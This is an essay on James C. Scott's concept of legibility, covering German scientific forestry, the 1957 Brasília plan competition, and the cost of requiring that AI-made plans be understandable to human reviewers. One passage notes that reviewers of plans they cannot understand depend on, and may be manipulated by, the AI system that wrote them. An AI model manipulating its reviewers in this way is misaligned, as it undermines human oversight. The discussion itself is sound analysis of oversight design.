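# Costs of imposed legibility in state planning and in AI plans

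## Legibility, high modernism and practical knowledge

Legibility is the property of being simple and standard enough for a distant official or overseer to read, check and act on. James C. Scott (1936–2024), a political scientist and anthropologist at Yale University, gave the word this sense in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a book about why so many well-meant state schemes of the twentieth century ended in disaster. To tax people, conscript them or relieve their poverty, a state has to know who they are and what they own, and early states knew little about either. Over several centuries, officials introduced permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, land registers and planned towns, each of which turned complicated local practices into records that central officials could use. Scott argued that such records leave out most of what makes a place work, and that a powerful state can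 destroy knowledge the place depends on when it rebuilds the place to match the record.

People who think about artificial intelligence have a related worry, that letting people carry out only the AI-made plans they understand might leave them with simplistic and brittle ones, which work well under expected conditions and fail badly outside them. The rule is an obvious safeguard against bad plans, but Scott's history looks like a warning about its effects. How far it is one depends on what he claimed, which is less than the title of his book might suggest.

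### A road with two names and a tax on windows

Scott returned to the subject in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), a short essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound that opens with a road between the Connecticut towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it goes to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road for the same reason. Four other towns nearby each have a Durham Road of their own. These names cause residents no trouble, but if a driver crashed, was bleeding badly and told the emergency dispatcher that he was on the Durham Road, the dispatcher would not know which one he meant. On state maps the road is Route 77, a number that no other state road has, and milestones, township boundaries and the serial numbers on telephone poles identify every stretch of it.

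The gain here is large and almost nothing is lost, since residents can still say Durham Road. The example also shows that legibility depends on the reader. The lanes of Bruges around 1500 followed no overall design, and Scott points out that people who grew up there would have found them perfectly legible, while a trader arriving for the first time would have been lost. States want places that strangers can read, but residents sometimes have good reason to resist this, because an official who needs a local guide has a harder time collecting taxes or putting down a riot.

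Scott's other small example is the tax on doors and windows that France introduced under the Directory, its government in the late 1790s, and kept until 1917. Its inventor must have reasoned that the number of openings was roughly proportional to the size of a house, so an assessor could count them from outside. Peasants responded by building and altering their houses to have as few openings as possible. The treasury could recover the lost revenue by raising the rate per opening, but the houses stayed dark and badly aired, and Scott writes that the effects on rural health lasted for more than a century. The number of openings was a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what is really wanted but can diverge from it. It seems to have tracked house size quite well until the tax gave people a reason to reduce it.

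Scott cites Eugen Weber, a historian of rural France, for the tax and gives no figures for the damage to health. The evidence is better for England, which introduced its own window tax in 1696 and kept it for more than a century and a half. Oates and Schwab (2015), in *The Window Tax*, describe people boarding up windows and building houses with very few. An economics teaching blog, *Various teaching links* (2015), quotes the schedule for 1747 to 1757 from their paper. A house with fewer than 10 windows owed nothing, one with 10 to 14 owed sixpence per window, and one with 15 to 19 owed ninepence per window. A tenth window therefore raised the bill from nothing to 60 pence, and a fifteenth raised it from 84 pence to 135. Using local tax records on individual houses, Oates and Schwab found compelling evidence of avoidance. They also made a rough calculation of the tax's "excess burden", the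 loss to householders beyond what the government collected. That calculation is close to an estimate of the cost of legibility, which is the value lost because a legible option replaced the best available one.

Officials sometimes knowingly accept that drawback. In 1785 the Austrian emperor had to choose between taxing land on its net income and taxing it on its gross income. Gross income was far easier to calculate, by multiplying the average crop per unit of land by the number of units and the average price of grain. But two farms with the same harvest would then owe the same tax even if one cost twice as much to work. The emperor chose gross income, and Scott comments that an administratively feasible procedure required some sacrifice of accuracy and fairness.

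### Four conditions for disaster

Scott uses power and ambition to explain how the harm can grow from a darker farmhouse to a famine. He compares state records to abridged maps that can change the places they depict once a state enforces them. His main example is the cadastral map, which shows who owns each parcel of land so that the owner can be taxed. Officials and courts act on the map's categories, and may stop recognising customary rights that don't fit them. In British India, the land settlement made the people who paid the land tax full owners, while millions of cultivators, tenants and labourers lost customary rights to the land and its products.

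In his introduction, Scott names legibility as one of four elements and writes that "all four are necessary for a full-fledged disaster". Legibility, the first, is the administrative ordering of nature and society through the registers, grids and standard names already described. The second is high modernism, his name for an ideology of strong confidence that society and nature can be redesigned from above on scientific lines. The third is an authoritarian state willing and able to use its full coercive power to carry out the design. The fourth is a civil society too weak to resist, usually after war, revolution, economic collapse or colonial rule.

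Scott writes that simplifications are ordinary tools of government, as vital to welfare and freedom as to a despot's plans, and that they make public-health measures and poor relief possible. He gives the modern beehive as an example. Harvesting honey from an old straw hive often meant destroying the colony. The modern hive has removable frames, spaced at a distance that bees naturally leave open, so a beekeeper can inspect it, take some honey and leave enough for the winter. Scott also distinguishes high modernism from science. He regards it as a faith that borrowed the standing of science without its scepticism, and whose believers tended to judge a farm or a city by whether it looked orderly. He thought it could even spur reform where planners who held it had to negotiate with organised citizens.

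Scott does not always list four elements. A later chapter, part of which appears online as *Excerpt from Seeing Like a State*, gives three, including the ordering of nature and society within high modernism. The longer list is more useful because it separates the act of simplifying from the belief that one can simplify everything. It also makes the theory easier to test. A disaster of the kind Scott describes would count against the theory if it happened in a country with a free press and a strong opposition, but a modest loss from a clumsy form would not, since he never denied that legibility has ordinary harms. Critics still argue over whether coercion or simplification did most of the damage in his cases, and his wording is consistent with either answer.

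### Practical knowledge

The four conditions explain why states attempt such schemes and why nobody stops them. Scott argues that the schemes then fail for lack of knowledge, because any plan for a farm, a factory or a city leaves out a great deal of the informal practice that keeps it running. Trade unionists have long exploited this in the work-to-rule strike, in which employees do exactly what the regulations require and nothing more, and production slows drastically. During a long dispute at Caterpillar, the equipment manufacturer, workers went back to the engineers' official procedures and dropped the quicker methods they had devised, knowing that this would slow the work and lower its quality.

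Scott calls what the regulations omit mētis, a Greek term for the cunning of Odysseus. He uses it for practical knowledge that people gain through experience in one place or craft and that is hard to write down as general rules. Riding a bicycle is the simplest example, since no written instructions would enable a beginner to do it at the first attempt. A better example is the harbour pilot. Captains of large ships know navigation in general, but near a major port they hand over control to a pilot who knows that port's tides, sandbars, unmarked reefs and traffic. Much of the pilot's knowledge would be useless in the next port along the coast.

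Scott contrasts mētis with techne, which is knowledge in the form of explicit rules. Techne proceeds in small logical steps, so it can be taught from a book and verified by a second person. Maize planting illustrates what can be lost when techne replaces mētis. According to legend, a Native American neighbour told the first settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. A farmer's almanac might instead give a date, such as May 20. Anyone with a calendar can follow the date, but it has to serve valleys and hills, the coast and the interior. Because the almanac's publisher fears a crop failure above all, the date errs on the late side, and farmers lose some growing time. Scott does not quantify the loss, and the story is folklore. It is still instructive, partly because the oak-leaf rule is also short and general. It works wherever there are oaks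 and squirrels, because farmers apply it by looking at their local oak leaves.

Some knowledge is hard to write down even to that extent. The philosopher Charles Peirce had people lift pairs of weights and judge which was heavier. With long practice they learned to detect quite minute differences, but they could not pinpoint what they were sensing. An overseer who insisted on reasons would have had to throw out their correct answers. But reaching an answer is different from checking it. Scott remarks that discovering a theorem takes genius and perhaps mētis, while its proof has to follow the rules of techne. When a result can be put in a form that others can check, it matters much less that nobody can explain how its author reached it.

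Scott anticipates the charge of nostalgia. He concedes that practical knowledge is often tied to domination, monopoly and exclusion, and that people gladly gave up some crafts, such as scrubbing clothes on a stone in the river. He claims that formal schemes cannot work without some of the practical knowledge their planners dismiss.

### Hayek's earlier version

Economists found this familiar. Friedrich Hayek had argued in the 1930s and 1940s that central planning fails because planners lack the knowledge they need. His opponents, including Oskar Lange, thought a planning board could imitate a market and then improve on it. Hayek answered that the facts the board would need are scattered among separate people as incomplete and often contradictory fragments. Many of these concern particular machines, materials and circumstances, and no planner could collect them all. Prices let people use this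 knowledge without anyone gathering it. When the price of tin rises, a manufacturer uses less of it without needing to know why it has become scarce.

DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, complained that Scott repeats this argument with little acknowledgement. DeLong, an economist who describes himself as a liberal Keynesian and not a follower of Hayek, found six references to Hayek in the book's index and none to Ludwig von Mises, who had made the case against planning in 1920. Hayek's 1945 paper on dispersed knowledge, his most relevant work, does not appear. DeLong suspected that Scott distanced himself from Hayek because he feared readers would take the book as an argument for free markets. The index count is hard to dispute, but the explanation of Scott's motive is speculation.

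It is less clear whether Scott's and Hayek's arguments lead to the same conclusion. Scott says in his introduction that large-scale capitalism homogenises as much as the state does, except that for capitalists "simplification must pay". DeLong calls this undemonstrated at best, arguing that firms that try to eliminate their workers' know-how usually fail and are replaced by competitors who value it. Farrell (2007), in *DeLong, Scott and Hayek*, replied that Scott's book does give reasons for disagreeing with Hayek, which are underdeveloped but in some respects compelling. Timothy B. Lee, in *Of Hayek and Rubber Tomatoes* (2010), placed Scott in Hayek's tradition, arguing that it covers bottom-up processes in general, including the competition between technical standards that produced the internet's protocols. *Markets and Metis* (2024) argues that the two disagree over prices, which Hayek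 thought indispensable and Scott counted among the simplifications.

If DeLong is right, the remedy for a harmful simplification is competition, because people can leave a firm that ignores what they know but cannot easily leave a state that does. But if Scott is right, any distant reader with money or authority to hand out, including a head office or a large buyer, will do some of the same harm as a ministry.

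### Reading the planner

Scott and Hayek both considered a planner trying to understand a society. AI plans raise the reverse problem, because someone has to understand the planner. A society is legible when people, land or nature have been rearranged or recorded so that a planner can read them. A plan is legible when those who must approve it can understand and check it. Either can be legible without the other. A tax office might hold perfect records on every household but set each bill by a formula that no taxpayer could follow. A council might adopt a one-line rule against building on a flood plain while the town stays as hard for a planner to read as before.

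A legible plan can be bad even when nobody has simplified the society first. DeLong retells Scott's story of the first railway from Paris to Strasbourg, which the official Victor Legrand routed straight east across the plateau of Brie, far from the populated Marne. The straight line was easy to read on a map, but the railway was ruinously expensive because it did not go where the passengers and goods were. Records of a society give officials power over the people in them, whereas an intelligible plan gives its reviewers power over the planner, so someone who admires Scott might still want plans to be legible.

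In 2023 the engineer Eric Drexler published his "open agency" model, a design centred on plan review for using AI on large tasks, such as building a factory or developing a drug. People state a goal as a prompt to several generative models, which return a variety of plans. Other AI systems criticise and compare the plans, and most are discarded. Separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule, while monitors check the results and prompt revisions. Drexler contrasted this model with the familiar picture of a single powerful AI agent that forms its plans internally and then acts on them. In a follow-up, *Role Architectures*, he adds that in an open agency "choice is a human function", supported by AI evaluation and explanation.

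The sentence that connects this to Scott is in a footnote, where Drexler remarks that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection". He offers it as a sensible habit of selection and says nothing of what it might cost. Harden it into a comprehensibility requirement, a rule that an AI plan may be carried out only if human reviewers understand it, and the cost is simple to define:

cost of legibility = value of the best plan on offer − value of the best plan the reviewers understand

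This can never be negative. It is zero whenever one of the best plans is intelligible, but otherwise the definition does not determine its size. The definition also overstates the benefit of dropping the requirement, because reviewers who drop it get the plan that looks best according to forecasts they cannot check. That plan may be worse than the modest one they understood. Scott's Cato Unbound essay describes a similar problem for police and tax collectors. An outsider in an illegible place depends on a local guide and, with no independent compass, is liable to be manipulated by that guide. Reviewers of an AI plan they cannot understand depend in the same way on the system that wrote it.

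Reviewers might also ask to understand something other than the plan. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by the researcher who writes as davidad, proposes that people should fully understand a scientific model of the world and a formal statement of what must not happen in it, and that software should then prove that a plan stays within those limits. He calls human judgement of outcomes buggy and inconsistent, and he trusts human judgement of plans even less. Since March 2024 he has marked the draft as largely outdated by a later programme, but the idea resembles Scott's remark about theorems in that people can rely on checking the plan instead of understanding it.

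Neither proposal includes a measurement of cost, so the evidence has to come from cases where somebody imposed legibility in practice. For both a village and an AI plan, we need to ask what someone simplified and for whom, what people lost, and how anyone measured the loss. The last question is usually the hardest to answer, because measuring a loss requires an alternative to compare against, and officials who redesign a place seldom keep the old one running.

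## Scientific forestry in Prussia and Saxony

In the first chapter of *Seeing Like a State*, James C. Scott uses German forestry as a parable about how any large institution with a narrow interest treats things it understands poorly. The parable rests on a factual claim, that forests simplified for easy counting grew very well for one generation of trees and then declined. This claim can be checked against records, because German foresters marked out permanent plots in the early 1870s that their successors still measure. The claim is partly wrong, and the part that holds up differs slightly from the part Scott stressed.

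### From counting trees to planting them

Between about 1765 and 1800, officials in Prussia and Saxony tried to manage state forests scientifically. The treasury wanted one number for each forest, the yearly revenue its timber could bring in. Foresters had traditionally divided a forest into as many equal plots as there were years in the growth cycle, and cut one plot a year. This works if equal areas hold equal amounts of wood, but the most valuable large trees were unevenly distributed, the maps were poor and the measures of stacked firewood were rough. Officials also feared a wood shortage, because heavy felling had degraded many old forests of oak, beech, hornbeam and linden, and scarce firewood might drive peasants to mass poaching. Several states held competitions to design more efficient stoves.

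Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made the first attempt at a more precise count, which Scott describes in detail. Beckmann surveyed a sample plot and sent assistants across it, walking abreast. Each carried a box of nails in five colours, one for each size class of tree, and marked every tree with the matching nail. Because each assistant started with a known number of nails, subtracting those left in the box gave the number of trees in each class. Mathematicians then calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree, or *Normalbaum*, of each class contained. They treated the trunk as a cone, whose volume is a third of its base area times its height, and checked the results against real trees. A trunk 30 metres tall and 40 centimetres across at the base would hold about 1.26 cubic metres. An estimate for the whole forest followed by multiplication:

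timber in forest ≈ (forest area ÷ plot area) × sum over the five classes of (number of trees × volume of the standard tree)

Foresters then used assumed prices to calculate the forest's value. They later compiled tables of timber volume by tree size and age under stated conditions of normal growth. With these tables, they could work largely from the office to estimate how much timber a forest held, how fast it was growing and how much they could cut each year. Their declared goal was to "deliver the greatest possible constant volume of wood".

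So far the foresters had changed only their records. But an old forest of many species and ages was hard to describe in such tables, and the decisive step was to replace it with a more uniform one. Foresters cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted large tracts at the same time in straight rows, usually with Norway spruce or Scots pine. Because all the trees in such a stand were the same age and nearly the same size, a single table entry could describe thousands of them.

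Uniform stands had advantages. Inexperienced crews could follow a few written rules, and merchants could buy logs of predictable length and width. Foresters could also run something close to a controlled experiment, because two stands of identical trees would differ mainly in the fertiliser or weeding they had received. In time, neatness became a goal in itself, and superiors judged a forest guard by how tidy his section looked.

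### What the tables left out

Foresters counted trunks in their tables, but villagers had used nearly everything else in the forest. They fed leaves to their animals and thatched roofs with them, ate fruit and nuts, and cut branches for bedding, fencing, hop poles and kindling. They used bark and roots to make medicines and tan leather, and made resin from sap. They also grazed livestock, hunted, trapped, burned charcoal and sometimes hid there. About three-quarters of the species in the old forests were broadleaved, and the conifers that replaced them supplied little of this. Scott calls the change a disaster for peasants, but notes that they kept grazing animals and taking firewood wherever the state could not police them, so the forest never fully matched the plan.

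Scott gives no estimate of what the peasants lost, and it would be hard to make one, since most of these goods were never sold or taxed. The peasants felt the loss at once, while the treasury did well for a long time. The new forests reversed the decline in the wood supply, raised the return on forest land and shortened the wait between planting and felling. In his essay for Cato Unbound, Scott puts the period of steady yields at low cost at nearly a century. By then the method had spread far beyond Germany. The first forester the British hired to manage the forests of India and Burma was German, and Gifford Pinchot, who later ran the United States forest service, trained at a French school with a German-style curriculum.

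According to Scott, the damage became clear only after foresters had planted a second generation of conifers. The first had grown so well because it drew on fertility that the old mixed forest had built up in the soil. Clearing away dead wood and undergrowth removed the insects, birds and fungi that would have renewed that fertility. Trees of one species and one age also gave specialised pests abundant food, and a storm strong enough to fell one tree could fell them all. Foresters responded with what they called forest hygiene. They put up nest boxes for birds that had lived in hollow trees and bred ant colonies that local schoolchildren looked after, but they kept the stands to a single species. Scott takes his estimate of the damage from the German forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote that two or three generations of pure spruce commonly lowered a site by one or two quality classes, a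 production loss of "20 to 30 percent".

### Did later generations grow worse?

The idea of a second-generation decline originated in 1923, when the forester Eilhard Wiedemann reported that large areas of second- and third-generation spruce in Saxony were growing poorly and looked unhealthy. Evans's review, *Sustainability of Productivity in Successive Rotations*, reports that in 8% of the plantations, later generations had fallen by two quality classes. If a fall of that size reduces production by 30%, as the top of Plochmann's range implies, the decline in these stands lowered Saxony's total spruce output by about 2.4%. Smaller declines elsewhere would add to this, but 2.4% is far below a general loss of 20 to 30%.

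Evans attributes most of the Saxon failure to planting spruce on unsuitable sites. Young spruce in Saxony and Thuringia now grows more vigorously than comparable stands did 50 or 100 years ago. *Evidence of productivity changes*, a chapter published by the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, concludes that investigations after the 1920s did not confirm an extensive problem.

Results from other countries suggest that how foresters treat the soil matters more than how many species they plant. In the early 1960s, foresters in South Australia found that their second generation of Monterey pine was growing about 30% less than the first, the sort of loss Plochmann described. The main causes were an invasion of grasses and practices that destroyed organic matter, such as burning the debris after felling. After foresters corrected these problems and planted better stock, later plantations of the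 same pine outgrew the first. In Swaziland, Evans followed a pine monoculture for 32 years on fixed plots that received no fertiliser. On most soils, the third generation held 11% more timber than the second at the same age. The worst case on his list is China, with a fall of about 10% in the second generation of Chinese fir and up to a further 40% in the third. Workers there commonly removed whole trees and all the organic matter from the ground.

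Some of the local uses that the tables ignored were slowly impoverishing the forest. For generations, peasants in parts of Europe raked up fallen leaves and needles, which removed nutrients that would have returned to the soil. FAO lists the end of litter raking among the likely reasons why European forests now grow faster.

The longest records come from the German plots. In *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870*, Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2014) analysed 36 spruce plots and 22 beech plots, all single-species and even-aged, which foresters had surveyed 10 to 20 times. Some plots had carried successive stands. A 75-year-old spruce stand was adding about 10% more timber a year in 2000 than one of the same age in 1960, and a beech stand about 30% more. The researchers attribute the faster growth mainly to warmer weather and longer growing seasons, along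 with nitrogen that reaches the soil from polluted air.

In a larger study, *Forest growth in Europe shows diverging large regional trends*, Pretzsch, del Río and colleagues (2023) used 642 plots across Europe, with surveys from 1878 to 2016. They estimated that spruce stands produced 18% more wood and branches by dry weight in 2015 than stands of the same age in 1915, and that beech stands produced 75% more. The plots are not a representative sample of Europe's forests, as the researchers acknowledge, but they show no sign of a steep general decline in pure spruce.

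These results do not quite refute Plochmann, because they show how growth changed over time, whereas his claim is about how a second generation grew compared with how it would have grown on undamaged soil. Warmth and extra nitrogen could have hidden a loss. Spruce gained less than beech, which would fit that explanation, but the beech stands were also pure, and the two species may respond differently to warmth. A proper test would need first- and second-generation spruce growing side by side in the same years on similar ground. Evans complains that records seldom survive from one generation to the next, and that researchers have usually compared generations only where someone was already worried. On the present evidence, declines happened on badly chosen or badly treated sites, and Scott was wrong to present them as the usual result of planting pure spruce.

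### The word *Waldsterben*

Scott writes that the term *Waldsterben*, or forest death, entered German to describe the worst cases of failing monoculture. But Germans associate the word with air pollution. EGO's *Waldsterben (Forest Dieback) in the 1980s*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of European history, applies it to damage that became visible across central, northern and eastern Europe from the 1980s, which people blamed on air pollution and acid rain. Der Spiegel's *Forest Dieback, Spiegel Article Series* (1981), which did much to spread the alarm, was about sulphur. The conservation group BUND Naturschutz, in *Waldsterben 1.0 in den 1980er Jahren*, recalls taking journalists to see dead forests on the Czechoslovak side of the Ore Mountains, sometimes two or three times a month.

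The forest dieback of the 1980s, the best known in German history, is poor evidence for Scott's account of monoculture, because its main cause was air pollution. *Der Wald in Deutschland*, the federal Thünen Institute's summary of the 2022 national forest inventory, attributes the decade's damage to this pollution and places most of it at middle and higher altitudes in the uplands. Silver fir was among the main victims, though it was not a typical crop of the new plantations. Hein (2023), a forestry professor at Rottenburg, notes that firs, oaks and spruces were already dying in noticeable numbers in the early twentieth century, and oak was not a typical plantation crop either. Planting spruce on poor soil may still have made some stands more vulnerable to acid rain. German sulphur dioxide emissions fell from 5.5 million tonnes in 1990 to 0.25 million in 2022, and foresters spread lime to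 restore the soils.

### An old quarrel among foresters

According to Hölzl and Oosthoek in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, the histories foresters wrote from the nineteenth century on presented scientific forestry as the necessary answer to over-exploitation, and experts backed by strong institutions as the only guarantee of a lasting supply of wood. Scott instead blamed scientific foresters for harming forests. Both accounts largely leave out the disagreements among foresters.

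By the 1880s some foresters were warning that pure stands in Germany were spreading disease and exhausting the soil. Henrik Hesselman, a forest scientist at Sweden's state research institute, toured the Continent in 1921 and described its forestry in terms much like Scott's. He contrasted a "mathematical" forestry, concerned with figures and yields, with a "biological" forestry that began with the soil. German adherents of the biological approach promoted the *Dauerwald*, or permanent forest, in which foresters fell selected trees, let seedlings come up by themselves and never open the whole canopy. Hesselman recommended mixing beech with conifers, since beech leaves enrich the ground, and was appalled by pure conifers on old beech land in southern Sweden. In the far north, however, he favoured clear-felling, because he believed the soil there needed sunlight to release its nitrogen. He wanted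 as much timber as anyone else did, and thought it rational to get it by suiting the method to the site.

There was also evidence in favor of pure spruce. Some of the first long-term trials, published from 1912 onward, found that it produced far more than any mixture on many sites. Wiedemann, who had documented the failing stands in Saxony, later reported similar results. A forester could therefore know about both the risk and the yield and still choose spruce. Scott's parable depends on planners being unable to see what they were leaving out. That may be a fair description of the first generation, but it is less fair to those who replanted spruce in the twentieth century, after decades of published argument.

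### Drought and beetles since 2018

All this evidence on growth has an important gap. Pretzsch and colleagues used only fully stocked plots and excluded any that storms or bark beetles had damaged. This makes sense for measuring how fast trees grow, but it removes the events in which a brittle forest would fail. The surveys in the later European study stopped in 2016, two years before the worst drought in the modern record of German forestry.

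Germany lost 461,000 hectares of spruce, or 16.8% of its spruce area, between the forest inventories of 2012 and 2022, according to the Thünen Institute. Standing spruce timber fell by 190 million cubic metres, or 16%, and pine overtook spruce as the country's most common tree. Timber stocks across all of Germany's forests fell from 358 cubic metres per hectare in 2017, the highest figure in the inventories, to 335 in 2022. A storm in January 2018 felled about 11 million cubic metres of timber, and the four dry years that followed left the spruces too weak to fend off bark beetles. Drought and insects accounted for 46% of all the spruce timber that died or was harvested over the decade.

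The yearly health surveys show that spruce died at a much higher rate than beech. The Thünen Institute (2023) reported a record death rate of 4.4% for spruce in 2022. A release from the science news service idw on the same survey gives 0.2% for beech and reports that spruce was dying over large areas below 700 metres. In the state of Saxony-Anhalt, the regional forest research institute NW-FVA (2022) found that 36% of the spruces in its sample had dropped out since the previous survey.

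The German government's scientific advisers on forest policy offer some support for Scott's prediction. *Einordnung wichtiger Ergebnisse der Bundeswaldinventur 2022 in Bezug auf waldpolitische Handlungsfelder* (Bauhus, Dieter and colleagues, 2024) traces the shrinking of Germany's conifer forests to the loss of pure spruce stands, mainly to beetles. But pure stands also held much of the spruce, so losses there could be large even if monoculture made no difference. The national totals do not isolate the effect of monoculture, because they do not compare pure stands with spruces in mixed forest at the same altitude during the same drought.

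Other species provide a rougher comparison. Foresters also planted pine in large pure stands, yet it lost less than 2% of its area over the same decade, and its standing timber grew by 3%. Growing one species in a block was therefore not enough to cause a collapse. Ash usually grows among other trees, but a fungus still destroyed 22% of its area, a larger share than spruce lost. Monoculture is brittle in the sense that a beetle outbreak in a pure spruce stand can leave a bare hillside, whereas when an ash dies in a mixed wood, the oaks and maples around it remain. Scott compares growing a mixed forest to sending out merchant ships of many different designs, some of which will still be lost.

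Climate and location explain much of the rest. Norway spruce is naturally a mountain tree in Germany, and Bauhus and colleagues note that broadleaved forest would cover most of the country if people left it alone. Foresters planted spruce on warmer, drier land lower down, where it grew well as long as enough rain fell. The drought then killed it first at low altitudes. Decisions made in the 1780s are also only part of the explanation, because the average spruce in the 2022 inventory was 73 years old and so dates from about 1949. War and felling for reparations had stripped large areas by then, and the Thünen Institute explains that spruce and pine were among the few species that could cope with open ground and for which seed was plentiful.

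Still, the explanation that trees were planted in the wrong places is partly compatible with Scott's. People who work from a general rule and pay little attention to the site plant one profitable species on hill and plain alike. Wiedemann's failing stands in Saxony were on the wrong ground, and so were many of the spruces that died after 2018. The soil exhaustion that Scott put at the centre of his account has weak support as a general effect, but there is much better support for his wider complaint that standardized forestry ignores differences between places and leaves forests poorly able to cope when conditions change.

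### Early gains and late costs

It is harder to say how much of this was a cost of legibility. Spruce was easy to count, but it was also a good crop. In the 2022 inventory it added 13.0 cubic metres of timber per hectare a year, against 8.7 for beech, and conifers supply more than 90% of the wood that German industry processes. An owner who did not care whether trees were easy to count might well have planted it. Private owners hold 48% of Germany's forest, and their land has an above-average share of conifers. Hölzl and Oosthoek point out that German forests came under central administration only in the Nazi period and in communist East Germany. Scott says that bureaucratic and commercial logic coincided here, which makes it almost impossible to separate the effects of legibility from those of the pursuit of profit.

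The gain from planting spruce was also large enough to offset considerable damage. If Plochmann's upper figure applied everywhere and cut the present growth of spruce by 30%, spruce would still add 9.1 cubic metres a year, slightly more than beech. This comparison is rough because the two species often stand on different soils and today's growth may already reflect some lasting harm. It also depends on measuring volume. Beech wood is heavier, and by dry weight beech now outgrows spruce. Pretzsch and colleagues estimate that in 1915 a 40-year-old spruce stand grew by 8.9 tonnes per hectare and a beech stand of the same age by 8.2, but that by 2015 beech grew by 14.3 and spruce by 10.5. The early foresters may have chosen well for the climate and market they knew, and their successors kept choosing spruce after the climate had changed.

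The choice was hard to correct because its effects took so long to appear. One crop of spruce could take 80 years, so a forester who planted a stand would normally be dead before anyone could judge how the next one grew on the same soil. Even if he had foreseen the trouble, ordinary accounting would have supported his decision to plant, since at an interest rate of 3% a loss a century away counts for about a twentieth of the same loss today. An inspector who visited in the middle of the nineteenth century would have seen tidy rows, rising revenue and a wood shortage averted, and by the measures then in use he would have been right to approve. Those measures left out the peasants' losses, which were visible from the start.

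The figures can still mislead in the same way. Sawmills can use dead spruce if it is felled in time, and forest owners used 86% of the timber from the trees that drought, storms and pests destroyed between 2012 and 2022. But beetles also killed many middle-aged stands, which had been growing fastest and would have supplied the harvests of later decades. Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025) forecasts that spruce will remain plentiful until 2035, but that from 2050 the stock and supply will be half what they were.

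## Brasília, a capital built from a simple plan

Unlike the Prussian foresters' spruce rows, the plan for Brazil's new capital had to compete against rival designs, and a jury picked it from 26 entries. Critics usually treat Brasília as a city that looks orderly from the air and works badly on the ground. The jury's written reasons survive, along with most of the losing entries, so we can check whether the jury picked the plan because it was easy to understand, and whether its faults came from that.

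### The competition of 1957

Brazilian politicians had proposed moving the capital inland from Rio de Janeiro since colonial times. Juscelino Kubitschek, who became president in 1956, meant to do it within his own term and set up a state company, Novacap, to build the city. The architect Oscar Niemeyer, who was to design the main buildings, suggested a competition for the layout. Its rules required only a plan at 1:25,000 (one centimetre to 250 metres) and a supporting report. Competitors could add forecasts of water, power, transport and farming. Niemeyer later told them to plan for at most 500,000 people. Tavares (2010) notes in *The Competition for Brasilia's Pilot Plan* that these light requirements led to 62 registrations and to entries of very different depth.

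Lúcio Costa, a leading Brazilian modernist architect, sent the jury one hand-drawn plan coloured in pencil and a report of 24 sheets, 17 typed and 7 of sketches. He apologised for its sketchiness and said that he didn't even have an office. He reasoned that a summary would be enough to show a sound idea and would let the jury reject a bad one quickly. Brazil's heritage institute has reprinted the report with the jury's papers in Costa's *Relatório do Plano Piloto de Brasília* (2018).

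Some of Costa's rivals had done far more work. *O Concurso de Brasília* (Braga, 1999), a dissertation on the seven prize-winning entries, contrasts Costa's sheets with the Roberto brothers' 30 boards. The brothers forecast population growth, set out a model farm and calculated that the federal district could feed no more than 805,494 people. Jorge Wilheim, who won no prize, supported his plan with a 230-page report on its social and economic basis.

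The jury cut the field to ten on its first day, 12 March. Its three foreign members, William Holford from Britain, André Sive from France and Stamo Papadaki from the United States, then deliberated by themselves and had a report ready by the morning of the 15th. Paulo Antunes Ribeiro, who represented Brazil's institute of architects, withdrew in protest at a choice he said had taken two and a half days. He thought nobody could pick a winner without studying the entries carefully, and proposed that the better teams draw up a plan together. The other jurors outvoted him on the 16th.

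### What the jury gave as its reasons

The jury listed eight advantages of Costa's plan, and two of them are about how easily a reader can take it in. The jury called the plan clear, direct and fundamentally simple, and compared it to Pompeii and to Wren's design for London. It also said that each centre leads on to the next, so that the plan is easy to understand. Costa also ended his own report by claiming that his solution was "easy to understand".

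The jurors went further in their individual statements, which Braga reproduces. Holford wrote that all great plans are fundamentally simple and that an idea nobody can communicate has no value. Sive said that in his experience the good projects were always the ones you understand at a glance. Papadaki wanted a capital that people could easily recognise as a whole, both from an aeroplane and from the ground.

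The jury also favoured Costa's plan because it was the only entry designed as an administrative capital, which came first on its list of advantages, and because its method of growth was the most practical. Its objections to the Roberto brothers' plan went beyond thoroughness. It called their land-use study the best in the competition and their building and finance programme realistic, but it found the plan inhuman because it controlled everyone's position and movement, and thought its standard unit would suit any flat site. Holford also argued, reasonably, that no firm could at that stage have produced a reliable programme with social and economic data and exact costs. If he was right, much of the extra detail was more precise than the available information could justify.

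But a short deadline favours a short entry whatever its merits. The critic Mário Pedrosa reported that Holford at first found Costa's entry superficial and was convinced only on the second and third readings. A juror can read 17 typed pages three times in four days, but could hardly do the same with 230, let alone with two dozen other entries waiting. Some people also suspected favouritism. The newspaper *O Estado de S. Paulo* complained that all three foreign jurors belonged to Niemeyer's circle, and Niemeyer was close to Costa. Pedrosa had shared these doubts but came to think the result fair. The jurors published the reasons they were willing to defend, and they may have had others.

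One of the jury's four criticisms was that Costa had not specified the regional roads, especially those to possible satellite cities. He also didn't say how the population would be distributed, so Braga had to estimate it from the drawing, and arrived at 98 residential blocks with about 4,300 people in each. The jury still concluded that the plan explained everything one needed to know at that stage. Holford, in a remark quoted in Time's *Kubitschek's Brasilia*, called it a city with "solutions, not problems, built in".

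### A zone for every function

Costa began with two lines crossing at right angles. He bent one to fit the slope of the land and ran it as a motorway from north to south, with most of the housing along it. The other, the Monumental Axis, is for public life. The presidential offices, the supreme court and the congress stand at its eastern end, followed by a double row of ministries. Further west are the cultural sector, hotels, sports grounds, the town hall, barracks, small industry and the railway station. Banks, offices and shops have their own sectors beside the crossing, which is a large platform with cinemas and restaurants above and the bus station underneath. Cars pass through without meeting a junction, and pedestrians have separate paths.

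The housing is divided into superblocks, squares about 300 metres on a side, each surrounded by a belt of trees. Apartment buildings of perhaps six storeys stand on pillars so that people can walk beneath them. Each superblock has a primary school, and every four share a church, secondary schools, a cinema and shops. The addresses also follow from the plan. Costa proposed a code giving the half of the city, the number of the superblock, the letter of the building and the number of the flat, so that a stranger could find any flat without asking for directions. Like the route number on the Connecticut road, this code provides legibility with very few drawbacks.

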